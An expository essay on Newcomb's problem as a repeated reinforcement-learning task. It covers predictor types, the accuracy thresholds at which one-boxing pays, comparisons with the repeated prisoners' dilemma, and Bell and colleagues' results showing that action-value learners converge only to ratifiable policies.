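# What changes when Newcomb's problem is repeated as a training environment

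## Newcomb's problem as a single choice and as a series of episodes

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A person makes one choice, and the payoff depends on what a reliable predictor expected that person to choose. Computer scientists have since turned the problem into a training task, in which a learning program faces the choice repeatedly and receives a reward each time. This changes the situation considerably, even if the payoffs stay the same.

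### The problem and the two arguments

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing.

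| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Most of Gardner's *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) is Nozick's restatement of the problem. Nozick suggested imagining the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains before making a forecast. He also specified that the opaque box stays empty if the predictor expects the chooser to decide by some random event, a condition that becomes important once the choice repeats.

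The dominance argument favours two-boxing. The million is either in the box or not, and nothing the chooser does now can change that. In each column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one.

The expected-value argument favours one-boxing. Someone who takes one box has almost certainly been forecast to do so and will almost certainly find the million, while someone who takes both will almost certainly leave with $1,000. The expected value of one-boxing is therefore nearly $1,000,000, and that of two-boxing is only a little more than $1,000.

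Nozick thought both arguments were powerful and saw the task as explaining what is wrong with one of them. Philosophers still disagree. In a 2020 survey by Bourget and Chalmers, which *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* cites, about 31% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards one-boxing and about 40% towards two-boxing.

Each argument rests on a general theory. Under evidential decision theory, people should choose the act that would be the best news. Each outcome is weighted by the probability of the forecast *given* the act, which favors one-boxing. Under causal decision theory, people should choose the act with the best expected effects. Because the act has no effect on the forecast, a causal decision theorist uses the same probability q that the million is present when evaluating either act. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing 1,000,000q + 1,000, so two-boxing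 is better for every value of q. A causal decision theorist can still admit that one-boxing is good news, since someone who woke up with no memory of the choice would be glad to learn that they had taken one box.

Everyone agrees that dominance reasoning can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who argues that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He is wrong because studying raises the chance of passing. The disagreement is about whether a correlation between act and outcome should also block the dominance argument when the act does not influence the outcome.

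Nozick used an example to suggest that people should not choose an act for what it indicates about a fact it cannot change. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills in middle age and also gives its bearers scholarly leanings. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he picks baseball because an academic career would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the choice of career cannot alter who the father was. But he cautioned that anyone who uses a clear case as a guide to an unclear one must also explain why the second is unclear, without appealing to a difference that would justify deciding it differently.

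### What makes the original one-shot

A one-shot problem is a decision that someone faces once, with no earlier rounds to learn from and no later rounds to influence. In Newcomb's problem that comes to four things:

- The chooser knows the rules in advance.
- The opaque box is already full or already empty.
- The chooser has no earlier payoffs of their own from this choice.
- Nothing later depends on the choice.

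Nozick states what the chooser knows: "You know these facts, he knows you know them and so on." The chooser also has evidence about the predictor, but it comes from other people's choices or from the chooser's own choices in other situations. Nobody in the story faces these boxes a second time.

David Lewis (1979) pointed out in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the box need not be filled before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on whether the million is there. Forecasting the choice beforehand is one good way to ensure this, but the forecast could also be made at the same time as the choice or even afterwards, provided the choice does not influence it.

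### The choice as a training task

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward from its environment, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. One complete run of the task is called an episode, after which the task starts again. In the simplest Newcomb environment, each episode is a single round. The predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, the agent takes one box or both, and the dollars it collects are its reward.

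The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, written as a probability for each, for instance "one-box with probability 0.9". An action value is the expected reward of taking a given action while the current policy stays as it is. The agent does not know the action values and has to estimate them. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study agents that keep a running estimate for each action. For a task with one round per episode, the usual update is

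new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × reward,

where α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one reward moves the estimate.

Suppose α is 0.1, both estimates start at zero, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. In the first episode the agent happens to take both boxes and collects $1,000, so its estimate for two-boxing rises to 100 while its estimate for one-boxing stays at zero. An agent that always picked the action with the higher estimate would now two-box forever. Designers therefore build in exploration, which means the agent occasionally takes an action that does not look best in order to learn what it yields. A common scheme is to pick the best-looking action with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small, and another action otherwise. Sooner or later the agent takes one box and very probably collects $1,000,000, which raises its estimate for one-boxing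 to 100,000.

An agent that also counts rewards from later rounds multiplies them by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for each round of delay. At 0.9, a million in the next round counts as 900,000 now, and a million in the round after that counts as 810,000. At 0, the agent counts only the current round's reward, which is how Bell and colleagues normally treat tasks that consist of one choice in one unchanging situation.

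Repeating the problem as a training environment can preserve only one of the four features of the one-shot version, the already-filled box, and only within an episode. The environment can fix the box's contents before the agent acts, after which the action cannot change them.

In training, the agent doesn't know the rules in advance unless a designer supplies them. The agent in the example did not know that a predictor was involved, and its only information about the task was two running averages. Unlike an agent facing a single choice, it also has earlier payoffs, which are all it learns from. In the first episode it has none, so its choice depends only on its starting estimates and how it breaks ties.

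In training, every reward also adjusts the agent, so what it does now affects what it will tend to do later, and some predictors will respond to that tendency. In the one-shot case, preparing for the problem and choosing are separate events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists can accept that a rational person should prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, and still hold that the rational act is to take both boxes once they are on the table. A training episode can be both preparation and choice, because the agent chooses between boxes that are already full or empty, and that choice helps shape the disposition it brings to the next pair.

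### Three kinds of predictor

The story does not specify how the predictor makes its forecasts, so anyone programming the task has to choose a method. There are three natural options.

A history-reading predictor forecasts the next choice from the agent's earlier choices, for example by predicting whatever the agent did most often in its last ten episodes. An action-matching predictor's forecast has a fixed probability, say 99%, of matching the action the agent takes. A policy-reading predictor has access to the agent's action probabilities but not to the action that will be drawn from them. In Bell and colleagues' version, the probability that the opaque box is full equals the agent's probability of one-boxing.

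For the chooser in the story, it makes no difference which kind of predictor is at work. If someone is firmly disposed to one-box and always has been, their past choices, the action they are about to take and the probabilities behind it all indicate one-boxing, so every competent predictor fills the box. The different kinds of predictor could make different predictions about a person who tosses a coin, but Nozick stipulates that the box is left empty when the predictor foresees a random choice.

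The clause excludes learning agents, because they have to explore, which makes some of their choices random, and because their habits shift during training. For an agent that one-boxes with probability 0.9 and did so in nine of its last ten episodes, the average reward for each action under each predictor is as follows.

| Predictor | Episodes where it takes one box | Episodes where it takes both |
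|---|---|---|
| History-reading (majority of last ten) | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Action-matching (99%) | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Policy-reading | $900,000 | $901,000 |

The history-reading predictor expects one-boxing from the agent's record and fills the box, so a stray decision to take both boxes earns an extra thousand. The policy-reading predictor fills the box nine times in ten, whichever action the agent then draws, so two-boxing again earns a thousand more. The stray decision is expensive only with the action-matching predictor.

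Two-boxing can lower rewards in other episodes, depending on the predictor. Under the history-reading predictor, each choice enters the record, and enough two-boxing will empty the box in later episodes. Under the policy-reading predictor, a single choice drawn from the policy changes nothing by itself, but a shift in the policy's probabilities changes the box's contents at once. Bell and colleagues prove theorems about what learners do in that situation. An action-matching predictor keeps no record. If its accuracy is fixed, the contents of the next episode's box depend on the action in that episode and on luck.

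### The accuracy at which one-boxing pays

Let p be the accuracy of an action-matching predictor. An agent that takes one box finds the million whenever the forecast was right, so one-boxing averages

p × 1,000,000.

An agent that takes both finds the million only when the forecast was wrong, and it always has the sure thousand, so two-boxing averages

(1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

One-boxing and two-boxing have the same average payoff when the predictor's accuracy p satisfies 2,000,000p = 1,001,000, or p = 0.5005. Above that, one-boxing pays more. At an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing averages $900,000 and two-boxing averages $101,000. If the predictor is no better than a coin toss, the averages are $500,000 and $501,000, so two-boxing pays more by the guaranteed $1,000.

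Many of the readers who wrote to *Scientific American* in favour of one-boxing calculated the same figure, and Nozick remarked that they were treating each extra dollar as equally valuable to them. That assumption may not hold for a person, but it holds by construction for a learning agent whose reward is the dollar amount. Lewis gave the general formula for the threshold, (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. Bell and colleagues use payoffs of 10 and 5 in place of the million and the thousand. With those payoffs, an action-matching predictor would need an accuracy above 0.75 for one-boxing to have the higher expected payoff.

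For Lewis, the accuracy that counts is the average of how often the predictor is right when the chooser takes one box and how often it is right when the chooser takes both. The overall share of correct forecasts can mislead badly. In the example above, the history-reading predictor is right about 90% of the time, far above 0.5005, but it is always right when the agent takes one box and always wrong when the agent takes both, which averages 50%. The policy-reading predictor is right 82% of the time overall, but its rates for the two choices are 90% and 10%, which also average 50%. In both cases the forecast does not depend on which action the agent draws, so two-boxing has the higher action value by exactly $1,000. A training environment with a "90% accurate predictor" could therefore reward either choice within an episode, depending on how its designer programmed the 90%.

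With an action-matching predictor of fixed accuracy p, each action has a fixed average reward, whatever the agent's policy is and whatever it did before. Bell and colleagues note that this version fits a regular Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the present situation and the action determine the probabilities of what follows. An agent that explores enough and adjusts its estimates suitably will come to favour one-boxing whenever p is above 0.5005, though this can take many tries when p is close to that threshold. At p = 0.51, one-boxing averages $510,000 and two-boxing $491,000, but rewards for the same action vary by $1,000,000, so the agent would need roughly 5,500 tries of each action before the gap between the averages reached twice its standard error.

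In one of the letters Nozick read, the economist William Bamberger complained that one-boxers compare the average payoff of people who take one box with that of people who take two, when they should compare the alternatives open to a given individual. A learning agent makes the comparison he objected to, but across its own episodes instead of across people. This doesn't settle whether the comparison is right for someone who chooses only once.

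The easy way for a programmer to set the accuracy at p is to wait for the agent's action and then fill the box so that the "forecast" matches it with probability p. But the action then influences the contents, so Lewis's condition fails and the case resembles the student and the exam. A causal decision theorist who knew how the program worked would therefore take one box as well. Robert Heppe, another of Gardner's correspondents, thought the original problem was no different, calling it "isomorphic with one in which the human moves first and openly". Nozick replied that anyone who says so has to explain why the original seems so much less clear.

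The harder way is to settle the box's contents before the agent acts. The program runs a copy of the agent with the same random numbers the agent is about to use, then makes the forecast differ from the copy's choice with probability 1 − p. Lewis regarded such simulation as the model case of a predictive process. Because the box is already full or empty when the agent acts, the causal decision theorist goes back to taking both boxes. Each choice has the same reward probabilities in both programs, so an agent that learns only from its rewards will learn the same action values in either.

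## A predictor that learns from earlier rounds

If the predictor learns from earlier rounds, taking both boxes in one round can leave the opaque box empty in a later one. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas* (Schmidt-Petri 2004, published in *Philosophy of Science* in 2005) argues that the difference between one round and many explains why both answers to Newcomb's problem seem right.

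Schmidt-Petri starts from David Lewis's result that Newcomb's problem can be modelled as a prisoners' dilemma, in which taking one box corresponds to cooperating. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and he takes its relevant results to be that players should not cooperate if they meet once, but should if the game repeats an indefinite number of times. Causal decision theorists would therefore be right about the one-shot problem, and one-boxers about the repeated one. According to Schmidt-Petri, Nozick's wording leaves open which of the two he meant, so people who picture a single occasion favour two-boxing and people who picture a series favour one-boxing.

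### From the prisoners' dilemma to the two boxes

*Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici, 2023) describes a version of the dilemma in which two prisoners who cannot communicate each decide whether to confess. If both confess, each serves nine years. If neither does, each serves one year. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. Each prisoner is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both serve less time if neither confesses than if both do.

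Lewis replaced the prison sentences with boxes. Each prisoner may take a transparent box containing $1,000. If he leaves it, he gets nothing for doing so, but the other prisoner receives $1,000,000 in an opaque box. One prisoner's payoffs are then the same as those in Newcomb's problem:

| | The other leaves his $1,000 | The other takes his $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
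| Take the $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Matching payoffs are not enough, because Newcomb's problem has a predictor and the dilemma does not. Lewis described each prisoner's situation by three conditions. He can take or leave $1,000. He may also get $1,000,000, but nothing he does now affects whether he will. And he gets the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand. The first two conditions hold in Newcomb's problem as well. Lewis began with the third condition of Newcomb's problem and changed it in steps until it became the third condition of the dilemma:

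1. In the usual story, the chooser gets the million if and only if someone predicts that he will leave the thousand.
2. Nobody actually has to make a prediction. The million only has to depend on some process whose outcome *could* justify one. A computer could send a pulse of current to a machine that puts the money in the box, without anyone forming a belief about the chooser.
3. One such process is simulation. Someone puts a replica of the chooser in a replica of his situation, and the chooser gets the million if and only if the replica leaves its thousand.
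4. The replica need not be exact. Another person in the same position will do, and the other prisoner is such a person. The chooser then gets the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand.

Lewis concluded that the dilemma is "two Newcomb Problems side by side, one per prisoner". His last step depends on the low accuracy threshold of 0.5005, since a fellow prisoner is probably a poor replica. With other payoffs the threshold can be much higher. In Badici's example, the opaque box holds $1,100 instead of a million, and accuracy must exceed about 0.95 for the expected-value argument to favour leaving the thousand. Below that, both arguments favour taking it. Lewis was willing to call even this a version of Newcomb's problem.

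He thought it rational to take the thousand in both problems, however alike the two prisoners were. His paper concerns a single meeting. Schmidt-Petri asks what happens when the meeting repeats.

### What one choice is worth when the predictor copies it

Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box exactly when the agent took one box in the previous round. Game theorists call this rule tit-for-tat, which means doing whatever the other player did last time. Spohn's *Strategic Rationality* recounts that tit-for-tat was the most successful strategy in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran on the repeated prisoners' dilemma.

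Against this predictor, the agent receives whatever is in the current opaque box regardless of what it does now. Its choice makes two differences. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 now. Taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the next round's opaque box, and the agent will collect that million whichever choice it makes then. If γ is the discount factor, one-boxing is better when

γ × 1,000,000 > 1,000,

or γ > 0.001. The comparison is the same in every round, whether the current box is full or empty, so an agent with a higher discount factor should always one-box.

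At a discount factor of 0.9, one-boxing adds a discounted $900,000 and two-boxing adds $1,000. If the first box is full and the rounds never end, always one-boxing is worth $10,000,000 and always two-boxing is worth $1,010,000. Alternating, by taking both boxes when the opaque one is full and one box when it is empty, is worth about $5,270,000, because the agent gives up $1,000,000 every other round to gain $1,000.

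Spohn points out that a discount factor can also stand for the probability of another round. An agent that cares equally about money now and later should therefore one-box if it thinks the chance of playing again is more than one in a thousand.

The predictor can also make mistakes. Suppose it copies the previous choice with probability p and otherwise does the opposite. One-boxing then raises the chance of a million in the next round from 1 − p to p, and it pays when

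p > (1 + 0.001/γ) / 2.

With no discounting, the threshold is 0.5005, the same as for an action-matching predictor. At a discount factor of 0.9, it is about 0.5006. But the reason for one-boxing is different here, because the agent's choice causes the next box to be full.

A causal decision theorist who cares about later rounds will therefore take one box, because this has better expected effects. An evidential decision theorist will do the same. Someone who knows the rule and remembers the previous choice already knows whether the current box is full, so the present choice is no evidence about it. Both theorists then only have to compare $1,000 now with $1,000,000 next round, and both will switch to two-boxing if the discount factor falls below 0.001.

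The case for one-boxing in every round also depends on the predictor's rule. Suppose the predictor fills the box when the agent took one box in most of the last ten rounds. An agent can then repeat a ten-round pattern of six one-boxing choices and four two-boxing choices. Any ten consecutive rounds contain six one-boxing choices, so the box is always full, and the agent averages $1,000,400 per round, compared with $1,000,000 for always one-boxing. Repetition gives the agent a reason to one-box often enough to keep the box full, which can still allow a fair amount of two-boxing.

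### When everyone knows which round is last

Suppose there are exactly 100 rounds, the agent knows this, and it doesn't discount later money. The predictor again copies the previous choice, and the round-1 box is full. In round 100 there is no later box to fill, so the agent should take both boxes. In round 99, one-boxing puts a million dollars in the round-100 box, which the agent will get even though it will take both boxes then. One-boxing in any earlier round also fills the next round's box. The best plan is to one-box 99 times and two-box once, for a total of $100,001,000.

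Suppose the mechanical predictor is replaced by one who wants to forecast correctly and reasons about what the agent will do. She knows that a self-interested agent will take both boxes in round 100, so she leaves the opaque box empty in that round whatever the agent did before. One-boxing in round 99 can then earn nothing in round 100, so the agent takes both boxes in round 99 too. The predictor foresees this, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The agent takes both boxes 100 times, finds the opaque box empty every time, and leaves with $100,000.

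This reasoning from the last round back to the first is called backward induction. It gives different results in the two cases because the mechanical predictor responds only to the agent's past choices, while the strategic predictor also predicts what the agent will do given that round 100 is the last. The agent does far better against the mechanical predictor because that predictor gets the last round wrong.

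Backward induction affects two ordinary prisoners in the same way. Spohn, a causal decision theorist, accepts two-boxing in the one-shot problem, but he thinks that two people who play many rounds and never manage to cooperate are "terribly silly". He calls it a scandal that the theory of rationality still has no fully satisfactory account of why they should cooperate. The folk theorems of game theory show that, with infinitely many rounds, many more or less cooperative patterns of play are stable, meaning that neither player gains by departing from them alone. Spohn objects that real people know they will not play forever. Someone may be sure of playing at most a million times, and a known maximum is enough to start the backward induction against a strategic opponent.

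Game theory gives Schmidt-Petri only limited support. Never cooperating is also stable in the infinite game, since a player whose opponent never cooperates gains nothing by cooperating alone. The folk theorems therefore show only that cooperation *can* be rational when there is no known end, which is weaker than the claim that one should take one box. Against the mechanical predictor, the calculation gives a definite answer without these theorems.

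Spohn also reviews ways to stop the unravelling. Teddy Seidenfeld suggested to him that the chance of further rounds could depend on past cooperation, which would give each player an ordinary reason to cooperate. Another approach assumes that each player thinks the other may not be perfectly rational. If one player unexpectedly cooperates, the other may conclude that cooperating in return will keep the cooperation going. Spohn wants an account that also works for perfectly rational players.

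Spohn's own proposal starts with an agent who may believe, looking ahead, that its later choices and the other player's will be correlated. When each later round arrives, though, the agent will treat the other's choice as independent of its own and defect. Spohn thinks that an agent who foresees this should regard it as a trap and change how much it values cooperating in those rounds, so that cooperation becomes the better choice. He says the same should apply to the repeated Newcomb problem, though he admits that the proposal still needs to be worked out formally. It also requires changing the payoffs the agent acts on, which a learning program whose reward is the dollar amount cannot do itself.

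### Whether Nozick's predictor is playing a game

Lewis argued that each prisoner in a prisoners' dilemma faces a Newcomb problem. Schmidt-Petri needs the reverse claim, that someone facing Newcomb's predictor is in a prisoners' dilemma. That requires the predictor to be a player with payoffs, and Nozick doesn't give it any.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has argued that the predictor is not a player. Badici reports his three reasons: the predictor already knows what the chooser will do, the chooser's action determines the prediction, and the predictor has no preferences among the outcomes. Badici replies that a reliable forecast can still be false, so it need not be knowledge. He adds that the chooser's action does not cause the forecast, and that anyone who makes predictions must prefer true forecasts to false ones.

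The last reply gives the predictor a preference, but in a prisoners' dilemma both players must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A predictor who cares only about accuracy is equally satisfied by correctly forecasting one-boxing and correctly forecasting two-boxing. Sobel therefore holds, in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, that the only versions that qualify are those in which the predictor, like the chooser, prefers correctly forecast one-boxing to correctly forecast two-boxing. Without that preference, the predictor loses nothing if a long series settles into empty boxes and two-boxing, and has no reason of its own to try to start cooperation.

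The mechanical predictor avoids this problem because it needs no payoffs, only a rule that makes the contents of the next box depend on the last choice. The better argument for one-boxing in a repeated problem therefore doesn't rely on the comparison with two prisoners.

Sobel had earlier objected to Lewis's original claim, arguing that some prisoners' dilemmas are not Newcomb problems. As Badici explains it, a prisoner may be nearly certain that he will take the thousand and, for unrelated reasons, nearly certain that the other prisoner will too. He is then nearly certain that they will choose alike. But he also thinks that if he left the thousand, the other would still take his, so his choice is no evidence about the other's. Badici accepts the example but denies that it counts against Lewis, because Lewis's replicas must reason similarly, and happening to make the same choice is not enough.

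Bermúdez objects that players in a prisoners' dilemma must take all four outcomes seriously. If they are confident that they are replicas, they will dismiss the two outcomes in which they choose differently, and so no longer face a prisoners' dilemma. Badici answers that Lewis never required such confidence, since an accuracy barely above one half is enough. This seems right for Lewis's payoffs. Woodward, in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, also rejects Lewis's claim, including the version in which the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side.

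Sobel's example is a bigger problem for Schmidt-Petri, who thinks the dilemma also explains why the predictor is so accurate. He argues that two players who each maximise their payoffs in a symmetric game will behave alike, so it is unsurprising that the forecast matches the choice, and there is no need for a supernatural predictor. But if every chooser takes both boxes and the predictor always forecasts this, its perfect record is no evidence of what someone who took one box would find. The expected-value argument works only if the predictor is also right about people who take one box.

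The calculation above applies only if the same chooser comes back, or at least cares about whoever comes next. Nozick's predictor has played many rounds, but each person it faced may have played only one. Suppose the predictor copies the previous choice and a different person plays each time. Someone who takes one box then gives up $1,000 so that the next person will find a million. A causal decision theorist who cares only about their own money will take both boxes, even if the line of people never ends.

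The predictor's long record may still lead some readers to think of a series of rounds, as Schmidt-Petri suggests. But many one-boxers are thinking of a single occasion, so the ambiguity can't fully explain the disagreement.

Hurley (1991), in *Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action*, offers a different explanation for the appeal of one-boxing. Two prisoners can together bring about an outcome they agree on, which makes cooperation attractive. Hurley suggests that people naturally but wrongly assume they can do the same with Newcomb's predictor. This would make one-boxing attractive even to someone who knows there will be only one round.

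Badici thinks the connection between Newcomb's problem and the prisoners' dilemma is worth exploring for repeated versions too, though he notes that a repeated Newcomb problem seems more contrived than a repeated prisoners' dilemma and differs from it in important respects. He also cites Roy Sorensen, who argued in 1985 that the same mechanism generates both repeated problems and that they have much the same solution.

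### Practice rounds before an unannounced real round

A programmer might try to build a Newcomb predictor for human players that learns from practice rounds and pays out only once. The program first runs perhaps 5 to 25 unpaid rounds and records the player's choices. Once the player has made the same choice about 90% of the time, the program forecasts that choice, fills the opaque box or leaves it empty accordingly, and runs one real round. The player knows how the program works but not which round will count.

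This setup has only one forecast and one payout, but it gives the player the same incentive as a repeated game. Taking one box in a practice round can help fill the real box later, because the program uses practice choices to make its forecast. Once the real round begins, the choice no longer affects the box's contents, but the player cannot tell which kind of round it is.

The calculation is easiest with a slightly different rule. Suppose that there are 19 practice rounds and one real round, and that the program fills the real box with a probability equal to the share of practice rounds in which the player took one box. A player who has lost count thinks that the current round has a 19 in 20 chance of being practice. If it is, one-boxing raises the probability of a full box by 1/19. On average, then, it adds

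19/20 × 1/19 × $1,000,000 = $50,000.

Two-boxing gains $1,000 only if this is the real round, so its expected gain is 1/20 × $1,000, or $50. A causal decision theorist will therefore take one box. If the program announced the real round, the same person would take both boxes, and the forecast based on practice would be wrong. Under the original rule, the forecast is the player's more common choice, so a player with a long record of one-boxing may be able to two-box once or twice without changing it.

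Nick Bostrom describes a related uncertainty in *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*. The chooser doesn't know whether the predictor has already acted or will wait, observe the choice and then decide what to put in the box. A causal decision theorist who plans to take both boxes has reason to think that the predictor will wait, which makes one-boxing better. But planning to take one box is a reason to think that the predictor has already acted, which makes two-boxing better, so each plan gives them a reason to switch to the other. This doesn't happen with the 20 rounds, because the chance that the current round is practice stays at 19 in 20 whatever the player plans to do.

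## A predictor that reads the learner's policy

A policy-reading predictor responds only to the agent's current probability of one-boxing, not to what happened in earlier rounds. The main results about learning in this situation come from Bell and colleagues (NeurIPS 2021), who proved that a standard reinforcement learner that never stops exploring cannot settle on one-boxing, even though always one-boxing earns more than any other policy.

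### Environments that respond to the policy

Their opening example is a driverless car. A company tests two driving styles, careful and aggressive, by having the car pick one at random each morning. Other drivers don't know which style it picked, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day. Careful days bring fewer accidents and somewhat longer journeys, and the company concludes that careful driving is better. It then puts many careful cars on the road. Other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting them off, so journeys take much longer than in the test and some of the safety benefit disappears. The test could not detect this effect because other drivers' expectations stayed the same whichever style the car picked that day.

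To model such cases, Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process, a Markov decision process in which the reward and next state may depend on the agent's policy as well as on the current state and action.

They think that, for AI, a predictor that knows the probability of each action is more realistic than one that foresees the action itself. A program can draw its actions with pseudo-random numbers that an outsider doesn't have, but anyone with the source code may be able to work out the probabilities. If that is too hard, the outsider can run the program many times and count how often it takes each action. Counting also makes the environment continuous, so a small change in the policy changes the expected rewards only slightly. Most of their results assume this continuity.

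The environment doesn't have to be rational either. In a Stackelberg game, a similar model from game theory, one player commits to a strategy and the other always gives the best response to it. Human drivers reacting to a driverless car probably don't always choose the best response.

### The two values in Newcomb's problem

Take the payoffs of 10 and 5 that Bell and colleagues use, and let x be the agent's probability of one-boxing. The opaque box is full with probability x whichever action the agent then draws, so the action values are

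one-boxing: 10x

two-boxing: 5 + 10x.

The policy value is the average of the two, weighted by how often the agent takes each action:

x × 10x + (1 − x) × (5 + 10x) = 5 + 5x.

| Probability of one-boxing | Action value of one-boxing | Action value of two-boxing | Policy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 8.75 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

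Two-boxing is better by 5 in every row, but the policy value rises from the top row to the bottom. An agent that learns action values compares the two actions within its current row. It doesn't estimate what it would earn in a different row, and moving to a different row is the only way to change what the predictor does. If the agent keeps shifting toward the action with the higher value, it ends up always taking both boxes and earns 5 per episode instead of 10. With the usual dollar amounts, it gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

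Some learning programs don't estimate action values and adjust the action probabilities directly. Policy-gradient methods are the best-known family. Bell and colleagues leave these to future work, but this example is simple enough to calculate by hand. The basic policy-gradient method makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. On average, its estimate of the slope, which is how much the expected reward rises as x rises, is the difference between the action values:

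10x − (5 + 10x) = −5.

The true slope of 5 + 5x is +5, but the basic method estimates −5 because it omits the predictor's response, which is worth 10. Raising x by 0.01 fills the box in one more episode out of a hundred, and the agent gets the extra 10 whichever action it draws. Because the estimate has the wrong sign at every value of x, the method pushes the agent towards two-boxing from any starting point except x = 1, where the agent never two-boxes.

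### What a learner of action values can settle on

Bell and colleagues study agents with two parts. One keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state, and the other uses the table to choose actions.

For the table, they consider three standard update rules, which differ only in how they count later rewards. Q-learning adds the discounted value of the action with the highest estimated value in the next state. SARSA uses the value of the action the agent takes next, and Expected SARSA uses the average value under the policy. In a task with one state and a discount factor of 0, as in their Newcomb example, all three reduce to a running estimate of a single round's reward.

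The paper considers two methods for choosing an action. An ε-greedy agent explores with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. A softmax agent divides each action's estimated value by a number called the temperature, then chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the result. If two actions have estimates of 10 and 5, the agent chooses the first with a probability of 73% at a temperature of 5, and more than 99% at a temperature of 1. Designers usually lower ε or the temperature during training, so that the agent explores a lot at first and later mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.

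The central theorem uses the philosophical idea of ratifiability. Ratificationists distinguish a decision from the act it selects, and hold roughly that a decision is rational only if its act still looks best once the agent has made the decision. In the learning version, the policy corresponds to the decision, and the action drawn from it corresponds to the act. A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if every action it takes with positive probability has the highest action value when the agent follows that policy. In the Newcomb example, two-boxing has the higher action value at every x, so always two-boxing is the only strongly ratifiable policy.

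The theorem has two conditions. The agent must be greedy in the limit, meaning that the probability of taking an action with a clearly inferior estimate falls to zero, and its estimates must become accurate if its policy converges. In continuous environments, all three update rules meet the second condition if the agent tries every action infinitely often and uses suitable learning rates. When both conditions hold, the agent's policy can converge only to a policy that is strongly ratifiable in every state the agent keeps visiting.

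The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that the agent's probability of one-boxing converges to 0.8.

1. The predictor's behaviour then settles too, with the box full in about 80% of episodes.
2. Because the agent continues to try both actions, its estimates approach the true action values, which are 8 for one-boxing and 13 for two-boxing.
3. From some point on, the estimate for two-boxing is clearly higher.
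4. An agent that is greedy in the limit must then let its probability of one-boxing fall to zero, so it cannot stay at 0.8.

The same argument works for every limit except zero. It requires only a stable policy, because a stable policy makes the predictor's behaviour look like a fixed fact about the environment. The agent doesn't need to know that there is a predictor or hold any view about causes.

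A softmax agent with a fixed temperature is not greedy in the limit, so it does a little better. Once its estimates of the two actions' values are accurate, they differ by 5, so at a temperature of 5 the agent one-boxes about 27% of the time and earns about 6.3 per episode. At lower temperatures it follows these correct estimates more closely and earns less, with 5.03 per episode at a temperature of 1.

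Bell and colleagues also prove that every continuous Newcomblike decision process has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. Some have several, which can differ in value. In one of their examples, the agent plays a coordination game with an opponent who draws from the same policy. Each player gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they choose differently. Always choosing *a* and always choosing *b* are both ratifiable. The only other ratifiable policy chooses *a* with probability 1/3, which makes the two actions equally good but earns only 2/3 on average. In games of this kind, a policy is ratifiable exactly when two players who both use it are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither would gain by changing strategy alone.

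A ratifiable policy can also be the best one. Bell and colleagues use a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which Death predicts whether a man will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and waits for him in the predicted city. In their version, the man gets 10 if he avoids Death and 0 otherwise, and Death goes to each city with the probability that the man's policy gives it. Always choosing the same city earns 0. Tossing a fair coin earns 5 on average, the highest possible. It is also the only ratifiable policy, because it makes the two cities equally good. A designer can use ratifiability to work out where a learner can stop, but still has to check separately whether that is a good place. Philosophers disagree about whether rational choices must be ratifiable.

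### Starting values when exploration stops

The argument against one-boxing depends on the agent continuing to try two-boxing. If it stops, its estimate for two-boxing may stay wrong forever. Bell and colleagues therefore define a weaker condition. A policy is *weakly ratifiable* if all the actions it takes have the same action value, whatever the value of the actions it never takes. They prove that if an agent's estimates become accurate only for the actions it takes infinitely often, any policy it converges to is weakly ratifiable.

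Every policy that always takes the same action passes this test, because there is no other action to compare it with. Always one-boxing is therefore weakly ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, and an agent that stops exploring early can keep one-boxing.

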